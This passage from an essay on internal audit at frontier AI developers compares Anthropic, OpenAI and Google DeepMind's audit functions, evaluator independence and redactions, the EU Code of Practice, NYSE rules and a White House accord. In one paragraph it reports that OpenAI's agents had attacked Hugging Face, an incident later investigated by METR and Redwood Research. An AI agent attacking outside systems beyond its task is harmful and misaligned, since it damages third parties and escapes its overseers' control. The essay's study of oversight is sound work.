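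METR did third-line work when it compared a risk report with the evidence behind it, but it published its review on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report came out. An internal auditor with access to both versions could have raised the problem before the report was published.

METR has also done something like an auditor's follow-up. It objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research itself. In May METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and promised a further review if the revision contained other changes that affected its opinion. If a developer doesn't act on its recommendations, METR's main recourse is to publish again, whereas an internal auditor can take the matter to the board.

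### Who controls what outsiders publish

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to its review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions had affected the evidence.

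Other evaluators may have had less freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

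Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved forward by 8 October.

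These replies answer only part of the concern. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish is not independent in the way Amodei described, even if the restriction is temporary. Removing secrets is easier to defend, but Reuters also quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings who says trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

An investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 shows the value and limits of outside access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent six days on site and saw more than a thousand logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's emphasis and tone after hearing its comments. They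 said the report identified anything else they had left out that was relevant to their conclusions.

Outside auditors are not automatically more independent than internal ones. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven weeks there, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Other evaluators may depend on fees from the developer, and any evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict with the company. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close links to AI safety. Internal auditors, however, get their whole income from the company and are easier for executives to capture, so their independence depends mainly on the board's willingness to protect them.

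Internal auditors still have better access and continuity than outside evaluators. They do not have to negotiate a new contract for each investigation, and they can check months later whether the company made a change it promised. That advantage will shrink if evaluators start working inside the companies permanently, as Amodei proposed. But outsiders can warn people the board does not want to inform, which internal auditors normally cannot do.

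A developer with both could also have its internal auditors check the redactions. They could compare the full report with the public version and tell the board whether each cut protected a real secret or only hid an embarrassing finding. For this to work, the board would have to give them access to the unredacted evidence and hear their conclusions before the company approved the cuts.

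## What rules require and what the companies have, to December 2026

In 2024, Schuett found from public information that no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, although Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, appeared to have internal auditors. By December 2026, Anthropic had a head of internal audit and OpenAI was recruiting an audit team. The evidence that any of these auditors examine AI models is weaker. OpenAI plans for its team to cover AI risks, but Anthropic's job notices for internal audit concern financial controls, and Alphabet's audit committee charter does not mention AI.

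### The EU Code of Practice

The rule closest to Schuett's proposal is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8, signatories divide up responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The division resembles the Three Lines Model, in which the third role is to assure the board that the whole process is adequate. The Code also allows this assurance to go to another independent body, and it suggests a chief audit executive for the role, "supported by an internal audit function, or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate".

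This does not require internal audit. It describes one way for a signatory to be presumed compliant, and leaves open what counts as an equivalent. If a team with another name were independent of senior management and reported to the board, it would qualify on any sensible reading. A company might also claim that its compliance department is an equivalent, though that is harder to defend when the assurance has to go to an independent body.

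Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8.

### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, which must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal controls. A company may outsource the function, but not to the firm that audits its accounts.

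Nasdaq, where Alphabet is listed and Anthropic applied to list, does not require companies to have an internal audit function. It once proposed such a rule but withdrew it after comment letters raised concerns, mainly about cost, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements*. In 2013 Nasdaq planned to try again. In 2026 the NYSE cited Nasdaq's lack of a rule as a reason to relax its own.

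Since 2013 newly listed companies have had one year to meet the NYSE's requirement. On 31 July 2026 the exchange told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that it wanted to allow five. Dunshee (2026), in *IPOs*, sets out its reasons. Companies had complained that it was difficult to build a capable team in their first year while also upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff. The NYSE thinks new directors would design a better function if they had time to learn the business. It also argues that investors have other protections, including the audit committee and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirements on internal controls.

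*IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IIA's chief executive, Anthony Pugliese, called five years "far too long" for a public company to go without this kind of assurance. The IIA's members would lose work if companies hired auditors later, but people well outside the profession also objected. CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* examined more than 100 comment letters and found that the vast majority opposed the plan or had concerns about it. Brad Schafer, an accounting professor, pointed out that the NYSE had not said how many companies found the deadline difficult, or estimated what a delay might cost. The Council of Institutional Investors noted that the SEC was itself proposing exemptions from Sarbanes-Oxley, one of the protections the NYSE relied on. One supporter thought one year was fast, though five might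 be excessive. The SEC had not ruled when the comment period closed on 8 September.

The NYSE's case is especially weak for an AI developer. Sarbanes-Oxley controls protect the accuracy of a company's accounts, so they are no substitute for checking how it tests its models. Under the proposal, a developer that listed in January 2027 could wait until January 2032 to set up internal audit. Even then, it could probably satisfy the exchange with auditors who rarely looked at AI, because the rule refers to risk management in general and the company decides which risks its auditors examine.

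### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, with four commitments but no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

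None of these commitments creates an internal audit function. A team that monitors model safety is managing risk, which is first- or second-line work. It would be a third line only if it took no part in management's decisions and reported directly to the board, and neither condition appears in the published list.

The external auditor comes closer to being an internal audit function, since the IIA allows a company to contract out the whole function. But contracting it out would require a standing arrangement in which the auditor reported to the board and later checked whether management had fixed the problems it found. The companies have agreed only to hire an auditor by a certain date and have set no deadline for the auditor to finish any work.

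Minimum standards could give internal auditors some of the criteria they lack. But their value depends on how demanding they are, and each company could write standards it already meets.

Internal auditors would report to a body like the board committee. Without internal auditors, the committee's members would hear about compliance mainly from the safety team and the executives, and their only independent source would be the external auditor. A company could therefore meet every deadline while its directors still faced much of the information problem that Schuett described.

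### Anthropic

Anthropic has an internal audit team for its financial controls. Its job notice *Head of IT SOX* describes a role on the company's "Internal Audit SOX team" (SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act), reporting to the Head of Internal Audit. The holder would test the computer controls behind the company's accounts and report on compliance to the board and its audit committee. A second notice, *Head of Business Controls*, is for someone to lead the financial audit and SOX programme.

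The IT role combines work from two lines. Its holder would design and implement controls as well as test them, so someone else would have to audit that part of the work. This may have been practical for a company hurrying to go public, but a mature audit function would separate the two jobs.

Anthropic also has a compliance department that tests controls. According to a job notice, its *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead* would run this testing, report to the Head of Integrity & Compliance, and keep Internal Audit informed about the programme. This is second-line work, so Anthropic distinguishes its compliance staff from its auditors. But neither this notice nor the one for the IT role mentions dangerous-capability tests, the Responsible Scaling Policy, or who the Head of Internal Audit reports to. That reporting line matters more for independence than those of the Head's staff.

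Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. A company owned by its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from several rules on independent directors, but they must still have an independent audit committee.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This could protect an audit chief who clashed with the executives, because most directors would not owe their seats to the founders' votes. But that protection depends on the trustees, and the founders helped choose the first ones.

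Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the steps before a release. The company's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. The board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks that other developers' models already pose.

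These are serious safeguards, but the red team and the two officers all take part in the decision, so none of them is a third line. Sharma asks who makes sure Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. An internal auditor could check this with little technical knowledge, by comparing the date of each approval with the date of the release. It would be harder to judge whether the executives were right to think no approval was necessary, because that depends on how heavily they relied on the argument about other developers. An auditor would need to see their drafts and talk to the people who wrote them.

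### OpenAI

OpenAI is building an internal audit team "from the ground up" and has advertised for three leaders. Two of the jobs are mainly about money and operations. The *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* would audit areas such as payroll, procurement and regulatory compliance, and the *Finance & Operations Audit Leader* would also investigate signs of fraud.

The third is closer to what Schuett had in mind. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* would deal with "emerging AI risks", which the company says include model governance, the origin and quality of data, security, and human oversight. The work would include examining system logs, code repositories and the rules on who can access what. An auditor with this remit could carry out the audit described earlier, of access to an unreleased model.

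The notice is evidence of a plan, not of completed audits. "Model governance" could include the tests that OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework, but the notice mentions neither. The phrase could also mean little more than tracking the AI tools that employees use. If OpenAI published the team's charter or first audit plan, readers could tell which meaning is correct.

The salaries fit Schuett's warning about scarce skills. OpenAI offers $342,000 to $380,000 for the technology job and $266,000 to $295,000 for each of the others. It asks for at least 12 years' experience in fields such as cybersecurity or technology audit, but will consider people who don't yet know about AI risks if they can learn quickly.

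OpenAI lists all three jobs under Finance. It describes the team as an "independent assurance provider" that will support reporting to executives, regulators and the board, but does not say who the team's head will report to. Placing the team in Finance need not break the IIA's standards, provided that its head also reports directly to the board.

According to an earlier notice, OpenAI's *Head of Internal Controls* was to test the company's controls and report on them to the board, the audit committee and the chief financial officer. That person was also responsible for safeguarding those controls, which makes this a second-line job despite its access to directors.

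Stokel-Walker explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Because it advises management on risk, the group is part of the second line.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above it and belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, which reduces the commercial pressure on him. Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards.

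The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal power over releases than any internal auditor would have. It still needs reliable information, and the Safety Advisory Group and the executives have a stake in the assessments they would describe to it. OpenAI could have its new audit team report to this committee on AI risks and to the audit committee on finance. The job notices refer only to "the Board", so it is unclear whether the auditors will deal with the Safety and Security Committee at all.

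### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has had an internal audit function for years and publishes more about it than the other two companies do about theirs. According to Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, the committee oversees the internal audit department's independence, responsibilities, performance and annual plan. Its chair meets the head of internal audit separately at least once a quarter, in line with what the IIA considers leading practice. However, the committee only "reviews" the appointment of the head of internal audit, while the IIA expects the board to authorise it.

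The charter does not mention AI. It makes the committee responsible for financial risks and for operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, business continuity and capacity. Internal auditors can still examine DeepMind, because the committee can investigate any matter brought to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and the charter describes its list of duties as a guide. But the charter does not require anyone to include model evaluations in the audit plan.

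Alphabet created a second committee in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. It did so after a proposed settlement with shareholders in which it also pledged to invest $500 million in compliance, according to Kohler's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*. The committee's charter, Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, mentions neither AI nor internal audit. It provides for reports from management but not for regular meetings with the audit chief.

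The reform may therefore have separated the directors who oversee these risks from the auditors who could check them. The gap is small for now because the same three directors make up both committees, but it would grow if the memberships diverged.

For Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, a group of shareholders led by a Canadian church pension plan proposed adding AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others, to the audit committee's charter. The group argued that the existing wording left it unclear whether the board formally oversaw AI risks. In the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board recommended voting against the proposal. It replied that all directors oversee AI, that the risk committee deals with AI-related risks "as needed", and that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change.

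The reply is reasonable on strategy, since AI affects almost everything Alphabet does, but it does not explain how directors get evidence about AI risks from anyone independent of management. The board mentions outside evaluators, such as Apollo Research, and internal committees that include senior managers and directors. It also describes an "auditable system of record" covering all of Alphabet's AI models and applications. Such a record would make an internal auditor's work much easier, but Alphabet does not say in the reply whether its internal auditors use it.

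### The three companies compared

The table separates finance from AI risk. "Not disclosed" means that the arrangement does not appear in the documents in the last column, but the company may still have it.

| Company | Finance audit | Internal audit of AI risk | Audit chief's reporting line | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with a Head of Internal Audit and a SOX team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; the SOX team reports on compliance to the board and audit committee | Job notices from Anthropic |
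| OpenAI | Team being built | Planned, including model governance; audits of the safety framework not disclosed | Not disclosed; the team will support reporting to the board | Job notices from OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Alphabet | Not disclosed | Audit committee oversees the function; its chair meets the audit chief at least quarterly | Committee charters and proxy statement from Alphabet |
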